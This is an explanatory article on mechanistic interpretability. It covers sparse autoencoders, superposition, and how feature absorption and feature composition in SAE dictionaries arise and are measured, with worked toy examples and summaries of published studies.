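# What makes a learned feature an interpretable unit: metrics for neural network internals and alternative targets

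## Features, latents and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which each layer updates until the final layer predicts the next token. Researchers call these lists activations. Training, rather than the engineers who design it, determines what the numbers represent, and nothing in the network labels them.

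*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering in three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. If the network is divided badly in the first step, no short description fits the resulting parts. The problem of carving a network "at its joints" is therefore to determine what makes a piece of its activity a proper unit of explanation.

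### Neurons, directions and superposition

Individual neurons, each a single position in the list, are often poor candidates because many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Some neurons do have a plain meaning, such as the ones in image models that detect curves. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, are also polysemantic, and Sharkey and colleagues judge whole layers too coarse.

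Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the list, and an activation can contain more or less of it. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general account. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the counterexamples and treats this account as an approximation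 that holds in some settings.

It has been hard to define "feature" more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which excludes any chemical structure that a protein-folding network has found and chemists have not. The third, which they leaned towards, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

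Representing features as directions may also explain why neurons are so often polysemantic. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit in it grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, so each neuron helps represent many features.

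Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, an active feature also produces weak signals for its neighbours, which is called interference. Rare features are seldom active together, though, and a nonlinear step can filter out weak signals. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the theory, counts a stored feature as useful only to the extent that its value can be recovered despite the interference.

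Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can lower prediction loss even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

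### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions in a network's activation space, outnumber its dimensions, and are present only a few at a time, then finding them is a version of an older mathematical problem called dictionary learning. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct the original network's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. These units are called latents to distinguish them from features. A latent is a candidate for a feature, and evidence is needed to establish whether it matches one.

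An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z with one number per latent, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a pattern that the encoder compares with x, and the function σ sets weak matches to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The rule for when a latent fires need not match the direction it adds.

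Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The natural choice for S is the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is called L0. But a small change in a latent's value usually doesn't change this number, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Early SAEs therefore used the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and its size is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

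In a toy example, the activation has two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of its input with each direction and subtracts 0.2 from each result. For x = (2, 0.1), the dot products are 2, 0.1 and −1.28, and subtracting 0.2 gives 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so z = (1.8, 0, 0) and only the first latent is active. The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0), and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

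The faint second component is gone, as it should be if it was only interference. But the first latent is 1.8 instead of the activation's 2, an error that the L1 penalty favours and researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 at 1.8 and 0.01 + 1.00 = 1.01 at the correct value of 2. A penalty on the number of active latents favours the correct value instead, with a loss of 0.51 compared with 0.55 at 1.8.

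Shrinkage is one reason for the variety of SAE designs. Four come up constantly:

- ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and rely on the L1 penalty for sparsity.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keep the k largest values on each input and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), spread the same budget over a whole batch of inputs, so that a complex input can use more latents than a simple one.
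- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a threshold for each latent, leave values above it unchanged, and penalise L0 itself by means of an estimated gradient.

Researchers often report explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the error of always guessing the average activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the guess. Another check is to put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. The result depends heavily on the baseline. By a common measure that compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero, the 16-million-latent dictionary of Gao and colleagues preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. By another measure, GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model trained with a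 tenth of its computing budget.

### Probes, precision, recall and ablation

Good reconstruction does not show what any single latent means, so researchers usually compare latents with a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the network's activations to decide a yes-or-no question, such as whether a word begins with S. They fit the weights to labelled examples. A k-sparse probe uses the latents instead of the activations, and at most k of them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, choose the k latents by fitting a probe to all the latents with an L1 penalty and keeping those with the largest weights. With k = 1, the probe measures how well the best single latent captures the concept. Researchers must decide in advance which concepts to look for, which Gao and colleagues, who tested single latents on 61 classification tasks, called a strong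 assumption about which features are natural.

Precision and recall measure how well a latent tracks a concept. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is high only when both are high. A latent that Bricken and colleagues studied at length responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, so its precision is 81%. Precision is 98% among its strongest firings and 25% among its weakest. Its recall is below 100%, since in a sample of texts it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. On each of them, another latent specific to Arabic script fired instead.

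Chanin and colleagues found that in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, latents for a word's first letter tended to have high precision and low recall when the SAE was sparser (low L0), and the reverse when it was less sparse (high L0).

Precision and recall also apply to a written explanation of a latent. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word *stop*" has perfect recall because it covers every case where the unit fires, but it has low precision because it also covers many cases where the unit does not. An automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a latent's firing from a description, can still be high for such an explanation if the score depends mainly on recall.

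Ablation measures a latent's effect on the network's output, while probes and precision measure what the latent correlates with. The experimenter sets the latent to zero, runs the rest of the network, and measures the change in output. When Bricken and colleagues did this to the Arabic-script latent, the network's predictions of Arabic characters got worse, while its predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts sometimes improved. SAE reconstructions are imperfect, so replacing the original activation with the edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the ablation with that of the reconstruction error. A careful experimenter instead subtracts only the latent's contribution from the original activation.

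In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that even a clean ablation of something a network uses may change little, because the network may have a second route to the same answer. Interventions that add a signal carry the opposite risk, because they can activate a pathway that is normally dormant and so change the output without showing how the network ordinarily produces it.

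### Four meanings of "interpretable unit"

People who call a latent interpretable may mean any of four things, and the Arabic-script latent helps to tell them apart.

People who call a latent interpretable may mean that a person can say when it fires. For example, the short description "Arabic script" predicts one latent's behaviour on new text rather well.

They may mean that it is atomic (it cannot be divided into simpler meaningful parts). This is much less clear, because the same dictionary has other latents for Arabic text, including one that fires on the first token of characters that the model splits in two. A description can also be easy to read and still name a compound, as "blue square" does.

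A third meaning is that the network uses it. An SAE is trained only on activations, so a latent could in principle reflect a pattern in the training text that plays no part in the network's predictions. The ablation result is evidence against this for the Arabic latent, but each latent has to be tested separately. Barez and colleagues list inferring a causal role from a coherent description among the field's classic pitfalls. A causal role doesn't imply a coherent description either, since a network may well use concepts that people have no words for.

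Finally, people who call a latent interpretable may mean that it helps with a task such as filtering a dataset, predicting a failure or changing a model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a latent can still be useful for control even when the explanation of its role in the network is wrong.

Their own survey divides the criteria slightly differently. It separates semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness and behavioural utility, which correspond to being readable, used and useful. It replaces indivisibility with recoverability, which is whether a method finds the true structure when that structure has been specified. Synthetic tests meet this condition, but nobody knows the true list of features in a language model.

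None of the four criteria can serve as a training objective. Judging readability requires a reader for every latent, and testing causal role requires a separate experiment for each one. Usefulness depends on tasks that come up later, and indivisibility has no agreed test. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure how good a dictionary was. They tried the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data together, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, so they inspected latents by hand and used several partial measures.

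SAEs use sparsity as a substitute for interpretability. This is reasonable because only a few of the world's properties apply to any one piece of text, and many features can be recovered from few dimensions only when few are active. But a dictionary can be sparse without being interpretable. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an unlimited dictionary with a separate latent for each input, which would reconstruct every activation perfectly at the lowest possible L0 but explain nothing. Sharkey and colleagues describe milder versions of this failure in ordinary SAEs, where representing two features with one active latent lowers the sparsity penalty. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific latent includes its direction. In feature composition, a single latent represents "blue square" and the dictionary lacks separate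 latents for "blue" and "square".

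## Feature absorption: how it arises and how it is measured

Absorption arises when one feature implies another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, and a text about pigs is always about a mammal. Chanin and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, call such a pair a hierarchy, with the general feature as the parent and the specific one as the child. Because the parent is present whenever the child is, an SAE can activate one fewer latent on inputs that contain the child by leaving the parent's latent off.

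### A parent, a child and two dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues first showed this with artificial activations, where they knew the true features. They used four features, represented by perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature was either absent or present at strength 1. One appeared on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. They then made a single change, so that one of the rare features (the child) appeared only on inputs that also contained the common one (the parent). The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly but no longer separated parent and child.

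The arithmetic explains why. Call the parent's direction f and the child's g, and ignore the other two features. The activation is f on 20% of inputs, f + g on 5%, and zero on the remaining 75%. One possible dictionary has a latent for f and a latent for g. Another has a latent for f and a latent for the combination (f + g)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the decoder direction at length 1. (SAE training usually fixes this length, because otherwise it could lower the L1 penalty simply by making the latents' values smaller and the directions longer.)

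| | Separate latents | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (20% of inputs) | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child (5% of inputs) | parent latent at 1, child latent at 1 | child latent at 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Expected L0 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Expected L1 | 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27 |
| Precision of the parent latent | 100% | 100% |
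| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 80% |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which is lower with absorption whether it counts active latents or adds up their values. The parent latent then fails to fire on a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent feature. Inspecting the inputs on which it does fire will not reveal this, because they all contain the feature.

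The gap arises because the parent latent's encoder row changes from f to f − g. The dot product of f − g with f is 1, so the latent fires when the parent feature is present alone. The dot product with f + g is 0, so the latent stays off when the child feature is also present. The parent latent's decoder direction is still f. The child latent keeps its encoder row but has a new decoder direction.

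Training can move from one dictionary to the other in small steps. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a family of solutions with a parameter δ that runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (fully absorbed). The parent's encoder row is f − δg and the child's decoder direction is g + δf. Reconstruction is perfect at every δ, and on inputs with both features the two latents' values sum to 2 − δ, so the loss falls as δ increases. Their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer. If its length is fixed at 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also decreases throughout, from 2 to 1.41. The proof doesn't show that training must end up in this family, but in the experiment it did.

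TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but a latent that stays off frees a place for another one, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features. In SAEs trained on a language model, the parent latent can stay off in a different way than in the toy model. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined tokens on which a specific latent fired and its parent did not. In TopK SAEs with k = 20, the parent latent's value before the TopK step was still positive on 85–96% of these tokens. The encoder had detected the parent feature, but at least 20 other latents had larger values.

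Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the child latent supplied a nearly fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78, and the parent latent supplied the rest. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Absorption was also partial in a looser hierarchy, where the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

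### The missing word "short"

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a feature whose correct labels they knew, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the new word's token, and they ran SAEs on the same activations. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. Spelling is convenient because the labels are unambiguous and easy to produce, the model does the task well, and each letter has thousands of possible child features, one for every word that begins with it.

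In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. In a test prompt full of words beginning with S, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "short" and "SHORT", fired there instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 points slightly towards S. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction as 6510 would have.

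Chanin and colleagues used an ablation to test whether the network uses this contribution. They took the network's score for the correct letter, subtracted the average score of the other 25, and measured how far this margin fell when they set each latent to zero. Removing latent 1085 lowered the margin by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. The network could also have produced this result by working out the spelling from the identity of the word. So they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. The large effect disappeared, which showed that the network's answer had depended on the S component inside the "short" latent.

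Absorption may make edits to latents less reliable. In a related experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the network's answer by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for a random other letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this unevenness, since switching off a latent that is already off does nothing. Chanin and colleagues did not test whether it was the cause here.

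### Splitting, and why it does less harm

Feature splitting also divides a general feature among several latents. In one layer 0 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for "starts with L", one for uppercase and one for lowercase. They detect such cases with k-sparse probes. The probe for L does moderately well with one latent. A second raises its F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. For N, additional latents make little difference. They count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. By this measure, sparser SAEs split letter features more often.

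They regard splitting as mostly harmless. The two latents that share "starts with L" are both easy to find and describe, and for some purposes two may be better than one. Anyone who wants every word that begins with L can use both.

Absorption cannot be repaired this way. Recovering all the words that begin with S would require the main latent plus every latent that has absorbed part of the feature, and the examples for those absorbing latents show particular words without indicating a letter. In a TopK dictionary of about 65,000 latents, Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted around 79 absorbing latents per letter, and it took 26 of those to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

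### The original metric

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a procedure that they could run on hundreds of SAEs:

1. For each letter, find the main latents with k-sparse probes. Start with the best single latent and add another as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If a letter has more than 200 of these, take a random sample of 200.
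3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much every latent contributes to the network's spelling answer. They use integrated gradients for this, a faster approximation to ablating the latents one at a time.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the linear probe correctly assigns to the letter.

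Suppose the probe recognises 2,000 words beginning with S, the main latent misses 150 of them, and 60 of those pass the fourth step. The absorption rate is 60/2,000, or 3%. The other 90 misses lower the latent's recall but do not count as absorption. Across the 36 SAEs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied, the absorption rate had almost no correlation with the plain rate of missed tokens (r = 0.15). Some very sparse ReLU SAEs had no latent for a letter, so they missed many tokens without any other latent taking over.

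Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. These included the Gemma Scope SAEs, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. It showed no clear pattern across layers and varied widely from letter to letter. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák (2026) reports measured rates for dictionaries of 16,000 latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at a much less sparse L0 of 445.

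Both trends fit the toy model. A larger dictionary has room for more latents that respond to single words, and each of these is a potential absorber. A tighter limit on active latents increases the benefit of keeping a common latent off. Using a smaller or less sparse dictionary is not an easy fix, because larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better and sparser ones give a person fewer latents to read on each input.

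### The SAEBench version

Most later work uses a modified metric from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight tests for comparing SAEs. The modified metric replaces the ablation with a calculation of how much of the "starts with S" direction in an activation comes from the main latents and how much comes from others. Chanin and colleagues had already sketched this option.

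Let p be the probe's direction, x the network's activation, and $a_i$ and $d_i$ the value and decoder direction of latent i. The main latents contribute M, and the absorbing latents contribute A:

$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p$$

If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is smaller than the activation's own component along the probe, x · p, the token's score is

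$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise the score is zero. The SAE's absorption score is the average over tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench publishes one minus this average, so a higher published score is better.

On "short", the main latent contributes nothing, so the score is 1 and both versions of the metric count it as absorption. They differ on the partial absorption in the toy model, where the parent latent supplies 0.22 of the parent's direction and the child latent supplies 0.78. The SAEBench score for that input is 78%, but the original metric records no absorption because the parent latent fired. Karvonen and colleagues changed the metric partly because they saw such cases often. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved a main latent that still fired weakly, several latents that absorbed the feature together, or both.

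The new version also works in every layer. At around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention moves information about the first letter from the word's token to the position where the network outputs its answer. After that, ablating latents at the word's token has hardly any effect, so Chanin and colleagues could measure absorption only in layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26. The new version uses a calculation on directions, which still works after the information has moved. It also takes less compute and doesn't require a prompt that makes the network output the property as a single token.

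The SAEBench score doesn't provide causal evidence. It shows only that a latent's direction overlaps with the probe's, whereas the ablations in the "short" experiment showed that the network relied on latent 1085 for its answer.

SAEBench's default settings switch off the metric's three limits on absorbing latents. The minimum cosine similarity is −1, the minimum share that they must contribute is 0, and the maximum number of them is the size of the dictionary. Any active latent outside the main set therefore counts if its direction overlaps with the probe's by any positive amount.

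Suppose an activation has a component of 10 along the probe. The main latent supplies 8, and 20 unrelated latents happen to supply 0.1 each. The score is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, although nothing like the "short" case has occurred. Small accidental overlaps are normal in a crowded space of directions. Shrinkage can make matters worse by lowering the main latent's contribution, which makes the token more likely to meet the condition that M is less than x · p.

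It is unclear how much accidental overlaps inflate published absorption scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption fell as L0 rose. Accidental overlaps should become more common as L0 rises, so they probably don't dominate those results. The results in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) are less reassuring. Dalili and Mahdavi trained an SAE variant on GPT-2 whose latents switch on in groups, and reported both a mean absorption score and a score for full absorption. With groups of two, full absorption fell from 17.3% to 7.3% as L0 rose from 30 to 240, while the mean score rose from 7.7% to 17.8%, so someone choosing a sparsity level would reach opposite conclusions from the two scores.

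Absorption is worse in larger dictionaries on both versions of the score. On the SAEBench version, it worsened as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents in every design Karvonen and colleagues tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries.

### How much depends on the spelling task

Chanin and colleagues chose their thresholds by looking at examples. They report that any cut-off from 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 jump, just above 0 to 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the ablation gap would work about as well. This is good evidence that the exact values don't matter much for first letters in Gemma, but it is weak evidence about other features, whose clear cases may look different. Chanin and colleagues also describe the metric as a conservative estimate, since it doesn't count partial absorption or cases where two latents share the parent's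 direction about equally.

The absorption test also requires a network that can spell. Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns in the much smaller Pythia-160M on all their tests that use labelled concepts, including absorption. They attribute this to small models being less able to handle concepts such as spelling.

A more basic difficulty is that a person chose the feature "starts with S", and the metric counts a latent's departures from it as faults. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared all the tokens on which each latent fires with the tokens that begin with each letter. No single latent in their 36 SAEs matched a letter exactly. The best latent for B, for instance, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". For every letter, the corresponding latent fired on 25–90% of tokens where that letter came second, compared with 3–27% of tokens where it was neither first nor second.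 The SAEs seemed to have learned something closer to "this letter is near the start".

A letter's latent also misses some tokens for reasons other than absorption. The latent for B misses many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". The linear probe classified 84 of these verbs correctly, but another latent had absorbed the letter in only one of them. The network encodes the first letter of these words weakly. Overall, absorption explained only 19% of the tokens that a letter's latent missed, but the share was 50–71% in the larger and sparser TopK dictionaries.

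The same comparison complicates the idea of parent and child latents. If absorption works as in the toy model, the absorbing latent should represent a special case of beginning with the letter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents, and none fired only on tokens that its parent latent covered. This is partly true by definition, since a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires where the parent does not. About half of the tokens on which these latents fired did not begin with the letter at all, which is more informative.

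In one SAE, the main latent for "starts with S" missed 682 test tokens. Other latents had absorbed 486 of these, and a single latent accounted for 306 of the 486. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "RestController" and "isStatic", and only 56% of the tokens on which it fires begin with S. So "st" is not a child of "starts with S", but the two overlap, and where they do, the SAE uses the more specific latent. This case is further from a strict hierarchy than the toy experiment with a loose hierarchy, in which the child appeared without its parent only 5% of the time. Absorption may therefore affect many pairs of features in which neither is a special case of the other.

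### Absorption beyond first letters

The first-letter task remains the default. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary with an explicit hierarchy, still measures absorption on first letters and uses the 0.03 threshold for splitting. A few researchers have tried other features.

Dvořák applied both kinds of metric to whether a word is capitalised. A projection-based test detected absorption on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for random directions. An ablation-based test detected none on 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B and 273 in the larger Gemma 2 9B. The larger model did the task with 91% accuracy, and the ablation test detected absorption for spelling in the same layer. It still detected some when Dvořák made the spelling task harder, so that accuracy fell to about the same level. Dvořák concludes that the projection metric probably over-reports absorption for features that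 an SAE spreads over several latents.

This is one person's test of one property, on one family of models and one type of SAE, and the evidence for over-reporting is thin. The 95% confidence intervals for the 12% and the 3% overlap slightly. The projection test, as the post describes it, counts a token only if one latent dominates the others by a factor of three, whereas the SAEBench score adds up the contributions of any number of latents. The ablation test detects only a single latent that has taken over from the main one, so it could also have returned zero because several latents jointly absorbed capitalisation. The result is still a good reason not to treat the two versions as interchangeable. Dvořák also found that the ablation rate for spelling rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy on the task rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection rate stayed near 60%. This makes ablation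 rates hard to compare between models of different ability.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories. They use "absorption" to mean that a parent's latent stands in for its children, as when a dictionary has a latent for "fruit" but no separate ones for "apple", "banana" and "pear". This is the reverse of the "short" case, where the child's latent carries the parent.

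Their theory gives the point at which this becomes worthwhile. Each child's direction is the shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length α. If k children are active together, representing them separately costs λk in sparsity penalty and leaves no error. Using only the parent costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the lost details. The two are equal when

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

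With α = 0.5 and two active children, using the parent alone gives a lower loss once λ exceeds 0.5. The threshold approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. With only one active child, using the parent alone doesn't reduce the sparsity penalty, so it never gives a lower loss.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that, in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the similarity between decoder directions and the parent and child directions varied across word families in roughly the order the theory predicts. On held-out families, the partial correlations were −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. They had originally registered a different measure, based on which single latent wins on each input, but dropped it after finding that family size dominated it. The later result concerns the layout of the dictionary, so it doesn't measure how often a latent fails to fire when it should.

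Dalili and Mahdavi come closest to directly comparing spelling with other concepts, because they measured absorption on first letters and on families of related concepts in the same SAEs. At an L0 of 30, narrowing the groups from six latents to two cut mean first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7%. The same change raised absorption on the concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%, so tuning this design on spelling alone would have led to the worse setting for those families.

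## Feature composition and the search for indivisible units

Composition can happen to unrelated features, such as colour and shape, whereas absorption needs one feature to imply another or at least overlap with it heavily. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured shapes to explain why a larger dictionary may contain fewer of the basic features than a smaller one.

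### Six latents or nine

Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle) as six perpendicular directions of length 1. Every input contains one colour and one shape at strength 1, so its activation is the sum of two directions. One dictionary could have a latent for each colour and each shape. Another could have a latent for each of the nine combinations, with (blue + square)/√2 as the decoder direction for "blue square".

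| | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a blue square | "blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | "blue square" at 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The encoder can do this with a single ReLU. A blue square has a dot product of 1.41 with the "blue square" direction, and a blue circle has a dot product of 0.71. If the encoder doubles the dot product and subtracts 1.41, it gets 1.41 for the blue square and 0 for the blue circle.

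Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the nine combined latents because each input activates one latent instead of two. The loss does not penalise the three extra latents. With ten colours and ten shapes, separate latents would take up 20 places in the dictionary and combined ones 100, so larger dictionaries have more room for composition. The advantage of combining depends on counting active latents, since choosing one of nine options takes exactly as many bits as choosing one of three twice.

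The example relies on very regular inputs, because its nine latents can't reconstruct a patch of blue with no shape, or a strong blue with a faint square. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tried less regular data. They used two pairs of features and a network with only two hidden dimensions, which stored each pair as opposite directions on its own axis. SAEs trained on this network mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations of features. This happened even when the two features' strengths varied independently, and some SAEs still learned combinations when 75% of inputs contained a single feature.

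Commenters on the post objected that the SAE's training data gave no basis for treating the original axes as the true ones. In the first experiment, the two features always appeared together at equal strength, so every data point lay on a diagonal. The L1 penalty for describing a point along that diagonal is √2/2, or about 71%, of the penalty for using the original axes. Anders agreed that the data's actual features in that case were not the intended ones.

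The same calculation applies to the other experiments. When feature strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty is 0.94 with the diagonals and 1 with the original axes. When three quarters of the inputs contain a single feature, the original axes have the lower penalty, 0.63 compared with 0.77, so the sparsity penalty can't explain why SAEs learned combinations in that case. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, suspected that training in so few dimensions was getting stuck.

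### Two ways to measure composition

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they can't count how many a dictionary lacks. Instead, they examine the decoder directions for signs that latents share parts.

The simpler measurement comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of the m latents, they find the other latent whose decoder direction d is most similar, and they average these highest similarities:

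$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{j \neq i}\;\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The six separate latents score 0, while the nine combined latents score 0.5 because "blue square" shares half of its squared length with "blue circle". This metric is now the usual composition score. *Tree SAE* uses it, and *C²R* (2026), which proposes another training method, treats a high value as evidence of "a lack of atomicity".

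The other measurement uses a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and Leask, 2024) introduced the method. The score is the share of the directions' variance that the meta-SAE explains. Because a meta-SAE has far fewer latents than the original SAE, the score is high only if the same parts recur in many directions.

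For the nine combined latents, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents can explain 100% of the variance, since every direction is an equal mixture of one colour and one shape. Six meta-latents could still explain up to 75% for nine perpendicular directions with no shared parts, because they can reproduce some of the directions individually. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues explained 55% of the variance in a dictionary of 49,152 latents with only 2,304 meta-latents. Bussmann and colleagues also explained 55% on a different dictionary, but their meta-SAE was a quarter of the dictionary's size. It explained 42% for a Matryoshka SAE.

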